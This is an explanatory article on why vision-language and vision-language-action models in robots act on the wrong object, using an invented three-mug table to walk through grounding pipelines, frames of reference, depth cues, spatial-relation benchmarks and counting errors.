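# Wrong-object errors in robots: how vision-language models misjudge space and misread scene text

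## How a robot decides which object an instruction means

A wrong-referent error occurs when a robot selects or acts on the wrong object, although the instruction and the scene together determine which object is meant (the referent). A phrase intended to pick out one object, such as "the mug nearest the kettle", is called a referring expression. A kitchen robot asked for that mug has to link the phrase to a particular region of its camera image before it can act, a step roboticists call grounding. In *RoboRefer*, Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) distinguish tasks with one unambiguously described target from tasks in which a phrase is ambiguous or has several referents. They consider the single-target case crucial for pick-and-place work, where the robot needs one object and one destination.

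Two kinds of neural network now do much of the work of matching an instruction to an object. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and returns text, scores, points or boxes. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and returns robot movements. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes both. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a VLA that turns vision and language into motor control, and a companion VLM, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that plans multi-step tasks and coordinates with the VLA to carry them out. A newer version of the VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, followed on 10 November 2026. Only the company's robotics partners can use it so far, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026).

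*Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term VLA for systems that generate control commands directly, and excludes those in which a model only picks from a menu of pre-trained skills. This distinction matters for wrong-object errors because a menu entry is much easier for a person to interpret than a stream of motor commands.

### A table with three mugs

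An invented scene makes it easier to compare robot designs. A robot faces a kitchen table, and the person giving instructions stands on the opposite side, facing the robot. Positions are in metres from the robot's camera, where x is the distance to the camera's right and z is the distance in front of it.

| Object | x | z | Distance from kettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| White mug A | -0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
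| White mug B | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| White mug C, partly behind a cereal box | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Kettle | -0.10 | 0.80 | – |
| White sugar jar with a paper label reading "MUG" | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The speaker says, "Bring me the mug nearest the kettle." The distance between two objects is $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2+(z_1-z_2)^2}$, which gives 15 centimetres for mug B and 20 for mug A, so the speaker means B. The robot can interpret "nearest" without considering the speaker's viewpoint, because distance is the same from both sides of the table. It would have to consider that viewpoint to interpret "left", since the speaker's left is the robot's right.

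### A detector proposes objects and an image-text model scores them

The oldest of the three designs to be traced here keeps perception, planning and movement in separate programs. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, built a version of it on HomeRobot, a benchmark in which a simulated household robot fetches objects and delivers them. A detector, DETIC, draws a box and an outline around each object it finds, and a depth sensor supplies the position. The system then cuts each box out of the image and passes the crop to CLIP, an image-text model that learned from 400 million pairs of web images and text. CLIP converts the crop into a list of numbers $v$ and the goal text into another list $t$, and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them:

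$$s = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

The highest-scoring crop becomes the goal object if its score exceeds 0.28. Iranmanesh and Liu chose that threshold after inspecting a representative set of undisturbed runs, in which the true goal scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25. A simple program then drives the robot to the place labeled as the goal, issues a pick command, drives the robot to the destination and puts the object down.

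On the invented table, DETIC would ideally outline all three mugs, the jar, the kettle and the cereal box. CLIP would then have trouble with "nearest the kettle", because the phrase concerns two objects and each crop shows mainly one. Mugs A and B are both plain white, so their crops would probably score about the same, and the robot would pick whichever scored slightly higher. To get B reliably, a designer has to add a rule that compares the detected positions, so the choice of object depends on both the scores and that rule.

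The boxes, scores and winning label are ordinary data, so a person or a second program could inspect them before the arm moves and notice that two mugs had nearly tied. In the agent that Iranmanesh and Liu tested, however, the later stages used the label without verifying it again. They had added CLIP to the standard HomeRobot agent, which labels objects with DETIC alone, so their system represents a family of designs rather than a commercial robot.

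The same sequence can also steer a VLA. In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025), a robot has to find its owner's cup among others. A detector proposes regions for the general class, a matching step compares them with the personal object, and a highlight on the camera image directs the VLA to the best match. The paper describes a failure in which a distractor, an object that could be mistaken for the referent, gets the higher similarity score. The highlight then lands on the wrong cup, which anyone looking at the image could notice, and the robot handles that cup.

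### A VLM points, or names the objects in a plan

A VLM can process the whole image and the whole instruction together, so it can in principle relate the mugs to the kettle. According to its developer guide, Google's *Gemini Robotics ER* returns a list of labels, each with a point whose vertical and horizontal coordinates run from 0 to 1000. Developers can pass that list directly to a robot's control software or to a VLA.

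A point in an image is not yet a place in the room. Zhou and colleagues explain that a depth reading at the chosen pixel supplies the missing dimension. Suppose the camera's picture spans 0.75 metres to each side at a depth of one metre. A point on mug B then has a horizontal coordinate of about 542, and with B's depth of 0.80 metres the controller can recover its position:

$$x = 0.80 \times 0.75 \times \frac{542-500}{500} \approx 0.05$$

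A mistaken point on A would have a horizontal coordinate of about 250. The label might well read "white mug" whether the point is right or wrong, so checking the label is nearly useless here, and the point itself has to be checked. Zhou and colleagues prefer points to boxes partly because of scenes like the one around C, where a box around the mug would also include a lot of the cereal packet.

The VLM now chooses the object and outputs a point before the robot moves. A person can see which mug it chose, but can't tell from the point alone how close it came to choosing another object. Repeating the query helps a little, but how the answers are combined matters. For high-precision tasks, Google recommends querying several times and averaging the results, which is sensible when every answer marks the same object. If half the answers marked mug A and half marked mug B, the average would be about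 396, which at the mugs' depth is two and a half centimetres from the centre of the kettle.

Some systems instead use the VLM as a planner that names the objects involved in each step. Jung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Long-Horizon Task Planning in the Wild*, argue that plans in everyday language are often ambiguous or refer to things that are not there. For instance, a planner might shorten the request to "pick up the white mug" and drop the only words that singled out B. The module that receives this step then cannot choose among the three candidates. Jung and colleagues ask the planner to attach a location to each step, in the form grasp(target_text, bbox), where the second entry is a box in the image. Their benchmark accepts a grasp only when this box sufficiently overlaps one drawn by a human annotator. The area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover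 together, must be at least 0.5. A box around A would score zero against a box around B, even if the text matched.

A robot can also end up with the wrong object when the VLM hands the task to the controller. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a VLM that uses a VLA or a navigation program as a tool to carry out movements. If the VLM passes on only words, the VLA has to work out again which object they refer to. Even when the plan correctly names the mug nearest the kettle, the gripper can still close around a different mug.

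### A VLA goes straight from image and words to movement

In a pure VLA there is no handover. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) writes the whole system as one function:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, l)$$

The instruction $l$ stays the same, and $o_t$ is what the sensors record at step $t$: camera images and, in some systems, readings of the robot's own joints. The output $a_t$ is a list of numbers such as joint velocities and a gripper command, and $\theta$ stands for the network's learned parameters. No term in the equation stands for the chosen object. A VLA merges images, words and the robot's own state into one shared internal representation. *MANGO* (2026) contrasts this with older autonomous systems that split perception, planning and control into modules.

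On the invented table, the network receives the picture and the sentence, produces a short stretch of motion, and repeats with a new picture. Its choice of mug B is implicit in where the arm goes, so an observer can infer it only once the arm is moving. Even then it may not be clear at once, since A and B are 35 centimetres apart and the first part of either reach may look much the same. The implied target can also change partway through, because each new image starts a fresh computation. Even a correct reach doesn't prove that the network followed the instruction, because some policies ignore the named object and go where they usually went in training.

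Kawaharazuka and colleagues trace the approach from CLIPort, an early system that used CLIP's features to learn what to move and where to put it, to RT-2, which built robot control on a VLM pre-trained with internet data. More recent models such as π0.5 put a high-level stage before the low-level controller. This again provides an intermediate output that people can inspect, although it may describe a movement without naming the object.

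Working systems combine these designs. In *FIT-MAC*, Li, Dang and colleagues (2026) leave an existing VLA unchanged and add an object-selection step before it that can be inspected. A planner extracts the target and its spatial relations from the instruction, a detector called Grounding DINO lists candidates, and a VLM resolves the unclear cases. The system stores the selected object and rewrites the VLA's instruction to match. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, can specify exact gripper positions itself, without a specialised robot model beneath it. It pauses for seconds between movements, which is far too slow for most robot tasks, but a program could use the pause to compare the proposed gripper position with the mugs' positions before the arm moves.

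### What counts as a wrong-referent error

If the robot hears "the mug nearest the kettle" and brings A, it has made a wrong-referent error. Bringing the sugar jar or the kettle would also be a wrong-referent error. The error analysis in *NarrativeFlow* (2026) includes a model that mistook the landmark for the target, as a robot that brings the kettle does. The model received the instruction "place the spatula just behind the eggplant" and generated the motion for grasping the eggplant.

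"Bring me the mug" is ambiguous on this table because three mugs fit it equally well. The robot should ask which one is meant, but if it guesses and brings mug A, it has not chosen the wrong object, because the instruction didn't specify which mug. Bringing the sugar jar would still be an error, since it isn't a mug. Inventing an object is a different error from confusing two real ones. For example, the VLM might return a point labelled "teaspoon" on a bare patch of table. Google warns that its robotics models can produce incorrect information of this general kind, especially when a prompt is ambiguous or the input is unlike the training data.

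In a failed grasp, the robot chooses B and reaches for it, but B slips out of the gripper. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) found this pattern more often than grounding failures in its tests on a real robot. The system had isolated the correct object, but the grip was unstable or the gripper hit the object on the way in. In the rarer grounding failure, the system merged the target, a mustard bottle, with the mayonnaise bottle in front of it, approached imprecisely and collided with the mustard. This was a grounding failure but not a wrong-referent error, because the robot was still reaching for the right object. The same could happen with mug C and the cereal box.

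Other researchers make similar distinctions. *Guardian* (2025), which trains a VLM to detect robot failures, lists "wrong object manipulated" separately from imprecise grasping. *APT* (2026) has a broader category of language-following failures, which also includes carrying out the wrong step of a task, so only some of these failures concern which object the instruction means. Li and colleagues use the distinction to choose a repair. Their monitor checks for a wrong target first, so that the robot doesn't retry its grip on the wrong object. If the target is wrong, the monitor runs detection again. If the target is correct but the arm has stalled, it keeps the target and retries the movement.

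A success rate alone does not show whether a robot chose the wrong object or mishandled the right one. Infobae reports that a humanoid running Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeded 96% of the time in a pilot at two Mercedes-Benz plants, where it took metal brackets out of bins and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. That figure comes from Google DeepMind and does not show whether the remaining 4% were wrong brackets or dropped ones, which a factory would fix in different ways.

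### Why the wrong object matters more than the wrong caption

If a VLM captions a sugar jar as a mug, a reader can look at the picture and ignore the mistake, but a robot acting on the same label may grasp the wrong object and carry it off. Iranmanesh and Liu call this "kinetic failure". Their robot also stores the label in its map of the room, so the mistake continues to guide it after the camera has turned away. Their simulator uses a proximity check to pick up objects and does not model contact forces, so the experiment shows which object the robot chooses but provides little evidence about physical handling.

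Choosing the wrong object can make later steps go wrong too, even if the robot performs those steps perfectly. Suppose the full request is "Bring me the mug nearest the kettle and put the other two in the cupboard." If the robot brings A, it treats B and C as the other two and puts both away, including the one the speaker wanted. That mistake is reversible, but if the request is to pour hot water into the mug and the robot chooses the jar, the water ruins the sugar inside.

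## Left, behind, next to: errors in spatial relations

The meaning of words such as "left" and "behind" depends on the frame of reference, which is the viewpoint from which they are judged. This can be the camera's viewpoint, the speaker's, or that of an object with a front of its own, such as a chair. A robot that recognises everything on the table can still bring the wrong mug if it uses the wrong frame, or if it uses the right one but compares the objects' positions incorrectly.

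### Finding the mug left of the kettle

Suppose the speaker says, "Bring me the mug left of the kettle." A system that works step by step has to find the candidates (the three mugs) and the reference object (the kettle), choose a frame of reference, check whether each mug is left of the kettle in that frame, and select the one that is. VLMs and VLAs may not carry out these steps separately, but an error equivalent to failing any one of them can still lead the robot to choose the wrong mug.

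From the camera's viewpoint, the relation test compares horizontal positions:

$$x_{\text{mug}} < x_{\text{kettle}} - m$$

The margin $m$ keeps a small measurement error from deciding the answer. With the kettle at -0.10 and a margin of 5 centimetres, a mug passes if its $x$ is below -0.15. Only mug A, at -0.30, passes, so the answer is A.

To use the speaker's viewpoint, the system first has to convert the coordinates. If the speaker stands at $(x_s, z_s)$ and faces a direction turned clockwise by an angle $\theta$ from the camera's, seen from above, then

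$$x' = (x-x_s)\cos\theta - (z-z_s)\sin\theta$$

$$z' = (x-x_s)\sin\theta + (z-z_s)\cos\theta$$

where $x'$ is the distance to the speaker's right and $z'$ the distance in front of the speaker. Someone facing the robot has turned by 180 degrees, so the cosine is -1 and the sine is 0. If this person stands 1.80 metres straight ahead of the camera, the equations shrink to $x' = -x$ and $z' = 1.80 - z$.

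| Object | Camera's $x$ | Camera's $z$ | Speaker's $x'$ | Speaker's $z'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug A | -0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Mug B | 0.05 | 0.80 | -0.05 | 1.00 |
| Mug C | 0.35 | 1.00 | -0.35 | 0.80 |
| Kettle | -0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Sugar jar | 0.50 | 0.70 | -0.50 | 1.10 |

The kettle is now at 0.10, so a mug needs an $x'$ below 0.05. Mug A fails, but B and C pass. B is much nearer the kettle, at 15 centimetres compared with 49 for C. The speaker probably means B, but the system needs an added rule that prefers the nearest match to reach that answer.

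If the robot uses the camera's frame here, it brings mug A, which is wrong. A program that checks for ties or multiple matches won't catch the error, because exactly one mug passes the test.

The conversion requires the direction the speaker faces but, for left and right, not exactly where the speaker stands, because moving the speaker shifts every $x'$ by the same amount. A change of direction can change which relation applies. For someone at the robot's left-hand end of the table, looking along it, mug A is in front of the kettle and mug B is behind it.

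Researchers usually state which frame of reference their directions use. *Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026), a set of trials on a real robot arm, defines every direction from the robot's perspective, using its workspace rather than any single camera's view. This is sensible because one of the cameras sits on the robot's wrist and turns with it. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (Hoehing, Rushe and colleagues, 2025) uses the camera's view and keeps people out of its photographs, so that "left" can't mean a person's left.

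These conventions make tests fair, but they don't help when a person across the table says "left" and means their own left. Bringing A is a wrong-referent error only if something settles the frame of reference, such as the words "on my left" or a rule the household has set for the robot. Otherwise the instruction is ambiguous and the robot should ask.

### "Behind" needs a distance that the picture leaves out

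A mug counts as "behind" the kettle if it is farther from the viewer than the kettle by more than $m$: $z_{\text{mug}} > z_{\text{kettle}} + m$. From the camera, only mug C passes, with a distance of 1.00 against a threshold of 0.85. From the speaker's side, no mug is behind the kettle, although the sugar jar is.

Even from one viewpoint, people may disagree about C. It is 20 centimetres farther away than the kettle but 45 centimetres to the right, and many speakers would call it "right of the kettle". In *EmbodimentSemantic*, Jaber, S N and colleagues (2026) label simulated scenes with a program that gives each ordered pair of objects a single relation. When neither object seems to be on or in the other, the program uses the axis along which their positions differ most, so it would label C as right of the kettle. Tien-Smith and colleagues use the same boundary when they ask a robot to put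 one object to the left of another, requiring the object to end up within 45 degrees of the requested direction.

A harder problem is that one ordinary image doesn't contain $z$. The column in which an object appears depends on its sideways position divided by its distance, $x/z$. With the camera assumed in the previous section, the horizontal coordinates on the 0-to-1000 scale are about 250 for mug A, 417 for the kettle, 542 for B, 733 for C and 976 for the jar. These are in the correct left-to-right order, so a model can in principle read "left" from the image, but it can't read "behind" the same way, because moving an object twice as far away and twice as far to the side leaves it in the same column.

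An object's size in an image is only an indirect clue to its distance. Mug C, a metre away, looks 80% as wide as an identical mug at 80 centimetres, but a mug 80% as wide at 80 centimetres would look the same. Jaber and colleagues call this the size-distance ambiguity and list information that can resolve it, such as a depth reading, a second camera position, motion, or prior knowledge of the object's size.

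Height in the image is a better clue on a flat table, where objects farther away appear higher. If the camera looks straight ahead from a height $h$ above the tabletop, an object whose base is at height $b$ appears below the horizon by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{h-b}{z}$$

Suppose a level camera is half a metre above a table, with mug A 80 centimetres away and mug C one metre away. How far each mug appears below the centre of the picture depends on its height below the camera divided by its distance. This ratio is 0.625 for A and 0.50 for C, so C appears higher in the picture and is farther away. If A is raised on a box 15 centimetres tall, its ratio falls to about 0.44, and it appears higher than C while still being 20 centimetres nearer. A vision-language model (VLM) that relies on "higher means farther" would then wrongly judge A to be the farther mug. Many robots carry a depth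 sensor that could prevent this error, but a VLM benefits only if it receives the readings or if another program uses them to check its choice.

### Where a VLM gets left and right

A VLM cuts the image into small squares, called patches, rather than starting from a table of coordinates. A vision encoder turns each patch into numbers and attaches a position code recording the patch's row and column. The patches then enter the language model as a sequence, with a further set of position numbers. Information about left and right could therefore come from the encoder's code, the language model's numbering or ordering, or the content of the patches themselves, such as which way a handle points.

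Flipping an image changes all of these at once. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, changed them separately in small open models from the Qwen and InternVL families. Their main edit mirrored the encoder's column numbers and left the pixels unchanged. In an image $W$ columns wide, a patch in column $w$ received the number $W-1-w$. On the invented table, the patches showing mug A would keep their content but have column numbers from the right-hand side.

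The edited model usually gave the answer it would have given for an actually flipped image. On two-choice left-right questions about ordinary photographs, this happened 93.2% of the time for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 89.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 84.3% for InternVL3-2B. Without the edit, the answers matched those for the flipped image only 6 to 20% of the time. Mirroring the language model's position numbers instead changed at most 2.8% of the left-right answers that a model had got right for both the original and the flipped image. When Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's column information, left-right accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing.

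Some of those changed answers probably come from general disruption, since with only two choices, any changed answer becomes the opposite one. Shifting the column numbers by half the image's width, without mirroring them, also flipped about 80% of the answers. But the order recorded in the code does seem to matter, because random rearrangements flipped 19 to 31 percentage points more answers when they reversed the order of the two objects than when they kept it.

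In a follow-up analysis closer to what a robot does, Cui and colleagues gave the two Qwen2.5-VL models a referring expression and had them draw a box around the object it meant. When they mirrored the column code, the 7B model's box matched the one it drew for the flipped image on 57% of usable items, compared with 4% without the edit. The model tended to box whichever object the flip would have moved to the named side. So the position code can change which object a model marks, as well as which word it returns.

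The same method gives some evidence about depth, where the 7B model seems to use an object's height in the image as a clue to its distance. Mirroring the row numbers changed 44% of the model's answers about which object was closer, while mirroring the column numbers changed 20%. The row edit changed 51% of the answers that had followed the rule "higher means farther" and 17% of those that had gone against it. However, the second group had only 29 answers, the effect was weaker in the 3B model, and it did not reappear on another benchmark. The 7B model's answers followed the rule in roughly 85% of cases, about as often as the rule was correct, so the problem is with scenes where the rule fails.

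### Answering without comparing the two objects

If the encoder supplies usable information about left and right, it is odd that the models make so many mistakes. Cui and colleagues swapped the objects in each question to find out why. If the mug is left of the kettle, the kettle is right of the mug, so a model that compares them should change its answer after the swap. The models gave the same relation both ways in 64 to 93% of their wrong answers about left and right or up and down, depending on the model and direction.

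Several faults could produce this pattern. The model may fail to connect the relation to the right object, or it may fail to find one of the objects. It may also ignore the reference object and report where the other object is in the image. Mug A and the kettle are both in the left half of the camera's image, so a model with this last fault would call the kettle "left" when asked where it is relative to mug A. Qwen2.5-VL-3B also answered "left" too often, giving that answer to 71% of the left-right questions when it was correct for 48%.

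A robot can find every object correctly and still choose the wrong mug if it swaps the roles of the mug and the kettle. If the camera sees mug A to the left of the kettle and mugs B and C to its right, "the mug left of the kettle" is A. A robot that reverses the relation looks for a mug with the kettle on its left and chooses B or C.

Hoehing and colleagues also tried to separate finding the objects from relating them. Their benchmark, RocketScience, has 482 new image-text pairs, grouped in twos so that the images and captions in each group differ only in where the objects are. One caption might describe a chair to the left of a table, and the other a table to the left of a chair. A model has to choose the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. It earns the point only if all four answers are correct, so a model that gives the same answer regardless of the arrangement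 earns nothing.

| | Left and right | Depth | Proximity | All relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to reason first | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| o4-mini | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

Hoehing and colleagues put chance at 0.17, though four independent coin tosses would all be right only about 6% of the time. GPT-4o did badly on left and right by either standard. It was far better at finding the objects. When asked to draw boxes around both, it put them in the correct left-right order in 91 to 96% of cases, close to o4-mini's 96 to 97%. The models differed much more when they had to turn those positions into an answer, and o4-mini, which reasons before it replies, matched people on left and right.

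A robot's designer could reduce these errors by having the VLM mark the mug and the kettle and having ordinary code compare their positions. The code will apply the relation test the same way every time, but the designer has to choose the frame of reference explicitly. The code won't swap the objects by accident, though it will still return the wrong mug if the model marks the wrong kettle or misplaces a bounding box.

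Nearness was o4-mini's weakest category in the table. There is no agreed distance within which an object counts as "next to" another. Tien-Smith and colleagues require an object placed beside another to finish within 3 inches of it. Mug B, about 6 inches from the kettle, would fail, although most people would say it is next to the kettle. Hoehing and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by showing two images and asking which one fits "close to" better. A robot with only one scene could likewise compare the candidates in it, picking the nearest and stopping if the second-nearest is almost as close, as on the invented table, where mug A is only 5 centimetres farther from the kettle than mug B.

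### Seeing the table from another side

According to earlier research reviewed by Cui and colleagues, VLMs tend to adopt the camera's viewpoint when the frame of reference is unclear. An instruction such as "the mug on my left" instead requires the model to work out how the scene looks to the speaker. This is a short calculation for a program with coordinates and a known angle $\theta$, but it has been much harder for a VLM working from pictures.

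*LRR-Bench* (Kong, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tests position, depth, movement and rotation with synthetic images, some generated with an image model and others taken as screenshots in Minecraft. Every question has a yes-or-no answer. The score is $2(p-50)$, where $p$ is the percentage accuracy, and negative scores count as zero. Random guessing therefore scores about zero and perfect accuracy scores 100. Ten volunteers provided the human comparison on 40 randomly selected samples per task.

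On the easiest tasks, the best models did about as well as people. They scored 93 for identifying an object's position in the image and 90 for judging which of two objects was in front, while people scored 95 and 90. The models did much worse when the viewpoint changed. The best model score for naming the direction in which the camera had moved was 16, equivalent to 58% accuracy, while people scored 85. For judging whether the camera kept turning the same way, the best model score was 57, while people scored 90.

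Recognising which way an object faces was harder still for the models. People scored 100, but no model scored above 13, even after Kong and colleagues removed every other object from the image. To understand "the bag on the chair's left side", a robot has to know where the chair's front is. The test used a blocky sheep seen from a distance, so it may exaggerate the difficulty for a chair in a kitchen. The models recognised Minecraft images as such almost perfectly, so a general failure to cope with the game's graphics is a less likely explanation for the low scores.

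Asking a model to reason first gave mixed results here. It helped Qwen2.5-72B combine positions from several small pictures, raising its score from 17 to 47. On camera rotation, the same prompt lowered InternVL2.5-72B's score from 57 to 4. Kong and colleagues suspect that the written reasoning introduces new mistakes. A model that misjudges how the camera turned can reason logically from that mistake to a wrong answer.

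Later work points to the same weakness. *Seek-and-View Reasoning for Multi-View Spatial Understanding* (2026) describes SpinBench as a 2026 benchmark covering changes of viewpoint, movement, rotation and the relative pose of objects. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports that tests on SpinBench showed a wide range of VLMs to be poor at understanding rotation. If a robot can estimate which way the speaker is facing, there is a good case for converting the coordinates in code and using the VLM only to find the objects.

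### What has improved, and what clutter undoes

In 2023, Kamath, Hessel and Chang published What's Up, a benchmark of everyday objects photographed in controlled arrangements. The best baseline then had an accuracy of 60.4%, according to a comparison in *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026). The four small models that Cui and colleagues tested now score between 85 and 99% on the left-right questions in one of the benchmark's image sets. The two results cover somewhat different questions, but telling left from right in a tidy photograph is clearly less of a problem than it was.

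The same four models did worse on ordinary photographs. They correctly answered 72 to 93% of the left-right questions in the set that Cui and colleagues used for their main experiment, where each question had only two possible answers.

Wasi and colleagues chose difficult scenes for SpatiaLab. Its 1,400 questions are about images that contain more than 21 objects on average, over half of them only partly visible. A typical question links about two spatial relations, as in "the mug left of the box that is behind the kettle", so a model can fail on either one. If a model got each relation right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, it would get both right only 81% of the time.

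With four answers to choose from, people scored 87.6% overall and the best model, InternVL3.5-72B, scored 54.9%. In the relative-position category, the figures were 91.5% and 66.0%. When Wasi and colleagues removed the options, people scored 64.9% and the best model, GPT-5-mini, scored 40.9%. The free-answer version is closer to a robot's task, because a robot isn't given a list of options that includes the correct object. Wasi and colleagues also found that models repeatedly confuse which object a question refers to in a crowded scene, which could easily become a wrong-referent error on a robot.

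The results for o4-mini show how much accuracy depends on the scene. It matched people on left and right in RocketScience but answered only 64% of SpatiaLab's relative-position questions correctly. The two benchmarks are scored differently, so the percentages don't measure the drop exactly, but Hoehing and colleagues acknowledge that some of RocketScience's scenes are less cluttered than real ones. Prompting GPT-4o to reason helped a great deal in RocketScience, whereas Wasi and colleagues found that a similar prompt usually did little for accuracy in SpatiaLab or reduced it. Reasoning may help mostly when the model has already found the right objects.

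These benchmark scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released successors, so the scores don't show how well the newest systems handle clutter or another person's viewpoint. By 2025, reasoning models had solved left and right in clear photographs and were close to solving depth, but they still had trouble with nearness, rotation and crowded scenes. More recently, Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models that Jaber and colleagues tested, recovered many relations correctly in example scenes from a simulated robot but still made errors that depended on depth.

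### Training on spatial data

Training models on more spatial examples has produced real but narrow gains. Wasi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 40% of SpatiaLab and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy rose by 11 percentage points on multiple-choice questions but by only one on free-answer questions. For relative position, multiple-choice accuracy rose by 1.6 points and free-answer accuracy fell by 0.8. The model's starting scores in this experiment differ greatly from its scores in their main comparison, so the exact sizes of the gains may be unreliable. The pattern suggests that the model learned to choose among SpatiaLab's options more than it learned to locate things.

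Kong and colleagues tested three models that other researchers had tuned on 3D data. They found no significant overall improvement, and scores fell on almost all tasks. When asked which object was in front, for instance, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 83 when answering directly, while two specialised models derived from the Qwen family scored 81 and 66.

Cui and colleagues studied a more successful case, SpatialLadder, which other researchers had made by tuning Qwen2.5-VL-3B on spatial tasks. Combining its tuned language model with the original vision encoder kept the whole improvement, while combining the tuned encoder with the original language model did worse than the untuned model. In this one case, training seems to have improved how the language model used information the encoder was already providing. That fits the evidence that models often locate two objects correctly but get the spatial relation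 between them wrong.

A picture doesn't contain all the information needed to judge depth, so making better use of the picture isn't enough. Zhou and colleagues designed RoboRefer, the pointing model described in the previous section, with a separate encoder for depth, and trained it to work through phrases with several spatial relations step by step. This directly addresses the problem of the mug on the box if the depth reading is good, but it doesn't resolve whose "left" the speaker meant.

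### Spatial relations on a robot

Most of these tests accept a word or a letter as the answer, so a model can pass without identifying how the whole scene is arranged. Jaber and colleagues instead require a model to list the relations in a scene as ordered triplets, such as (bowl, is left of, plate). A triplet counts only if both objects and the relation are exactly right, so swapping the bowl and the plate makes it wrong.

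Jaber and colleagues took their simulated scenes from LIBERO, a set of robot tasks well suited to testing whether a robot chooses the right object. The robot always has to put a black bowl on a plate, but the scene contains two black bowls, distinguished by their locations. The target may be next to a small dish called a ramekin, on the stove, or between the plate and the ramekin. With seven objects in view, there are 7 × 6 = 42 ordered pairs to describe. They found that current VLMs often gave plausible relations but had difficulty with exact depth and with structure that depended on the viewpoint. The images are only 128 pixels on each side, which probably makes small differences in depth harder to detect than in images from a modern robot camera.

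Adding the list of relations to the instructions for existing VLAs, without further training, improved success on several combinations of task and VLA but made others worse. The arm may not follow the relations in a prompt even when they are correct, and a false one may send it to the wrong bowl.

Tien-Smith and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much these errors matter to a robot, because they compared spatial instructions with direct ones in the same physical scenes. They recorded 1,200 demonstrations of a person controlling a small robot arm and trained five VLAs on them. Three of the VLAs each completed the full set of 900 trials. The tasks included putting the pencil sharpener farthest from a yellow pen into a bowl and placing a green pen to the left of a red block.

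The harder trials combined familiar parts. During training, for example, a VLA learned to pick out upside-down objects, including a striped cup, and it also moved an upside-down white cup when told simply to put a white cup in the bowl. No training instruction referred to "the upside-down white cup". In the test, the VLA had to choose between an upright white cup and an upside-down one. A failure is therefore hard to blame on an unfamiliar object, word or movement.

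The three VLAs succeeded in 67.5 to 73.3% of trials on combinations they had seen in training and 40.7 to 52.0% on new combinations. The results for new combinations include a counting task that every VLA failed completely. Excluding that task raises the range to about 49 to 62%, since each of the six tasks contributed the same number of trials. In most of the remaining tasks, the VLAs failed mainly by choosing the wrong target or producing the wrong spatial arrangement.

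In 20 of the 50 new scenes for each task, Tien-Smith and colleagues repeated the trial with a direct instruction, which called for the same movement but removed the need to work out the spatial description. Success was 28 to 40 percentage points higher, reaching 82 to 89%, which shows that the arm could often have done the job. The VLAs had seen such direct instructions in training, which may have given them an advantage. To check whether familiar wording explained the difference, the researchers reworded both kinds of instruction, and the VLAs still did better with the direct ones.

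## Counting objects and finding the third from the left

To find "the third mug from the left", a robot has to identify the mugs, count each one once and order them from left to right. Even if it gets the order right, it can bring the wrong object if it misses a mug, counts one twice or includes something that isn't a mug.

### One mistake moves every later mug

From the camera's view, the mugs on the invented table are A, B, and C from left to right, so the third from the left is C. Suppose the VLM misses C, which is partly behind the cereal box, and mistakes the white sugar jar for a mug. Its list becomes A, B, jar, and the robot brings the jar. The total is still three, so the robot would not catch the error by counting the mugs.

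| Objects the model treats as mugs, from the left | Count | "Third from the left" |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (correct) | 3 | C |
| A, B (misses C) | 2 | none |
| A, B, C, jar (adds the jar) | 4 | C |
| A, B, jar (misses C and adds the jar) | 3 | jar |
| A, kettle, B, C (adds the kettle) | 4 | B |
| A, A, B, C (counts A twice) | 4 | B |

If the model only misses C, there is no third mug, and the robot can stop and ask. The other mistakes in the table give it no such warning. In general, a mug that is really in position $r$ ends up in position

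$$r' = r - k + e$$

where $k$ is the number of mugs the model missed to its left and $e$ is the number of extra entries there, whether other objects or repeats. In a row of ten mugs, missing the first one lowers the count by only one, to nine. But a request for any of the first nine positions now gets the wrong mug, and a request for the tenth gets nothing.

An error therefore becomes more likely the later the target comes in the count. If a model has a 5% chance of missing any given mug and makes no other mistakes, it finds the third mug about 86% of the time ($0.95^3$) and the tenth about 60% of the time. Mistakes beyond the target don't change the answer, so if the model's only mistake is counting the jar, C is still third from the left. When the model counts from the right, the same mistake changes the third mug from A to B.

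Two mistakes can also cancel out. A model that misses A but counts the kettle still gives B as the second mug. *OrdinalBench* (Tozaki and Miyamori, 2026) therefore checks the steps as well as the answer. Its 39,000 questions cover positions as high as 300, along paths from a single loop to a maze, and the model must write out each step of its count. Tozaki and Miyamori report that VLMs still have clear gaps in this ability.

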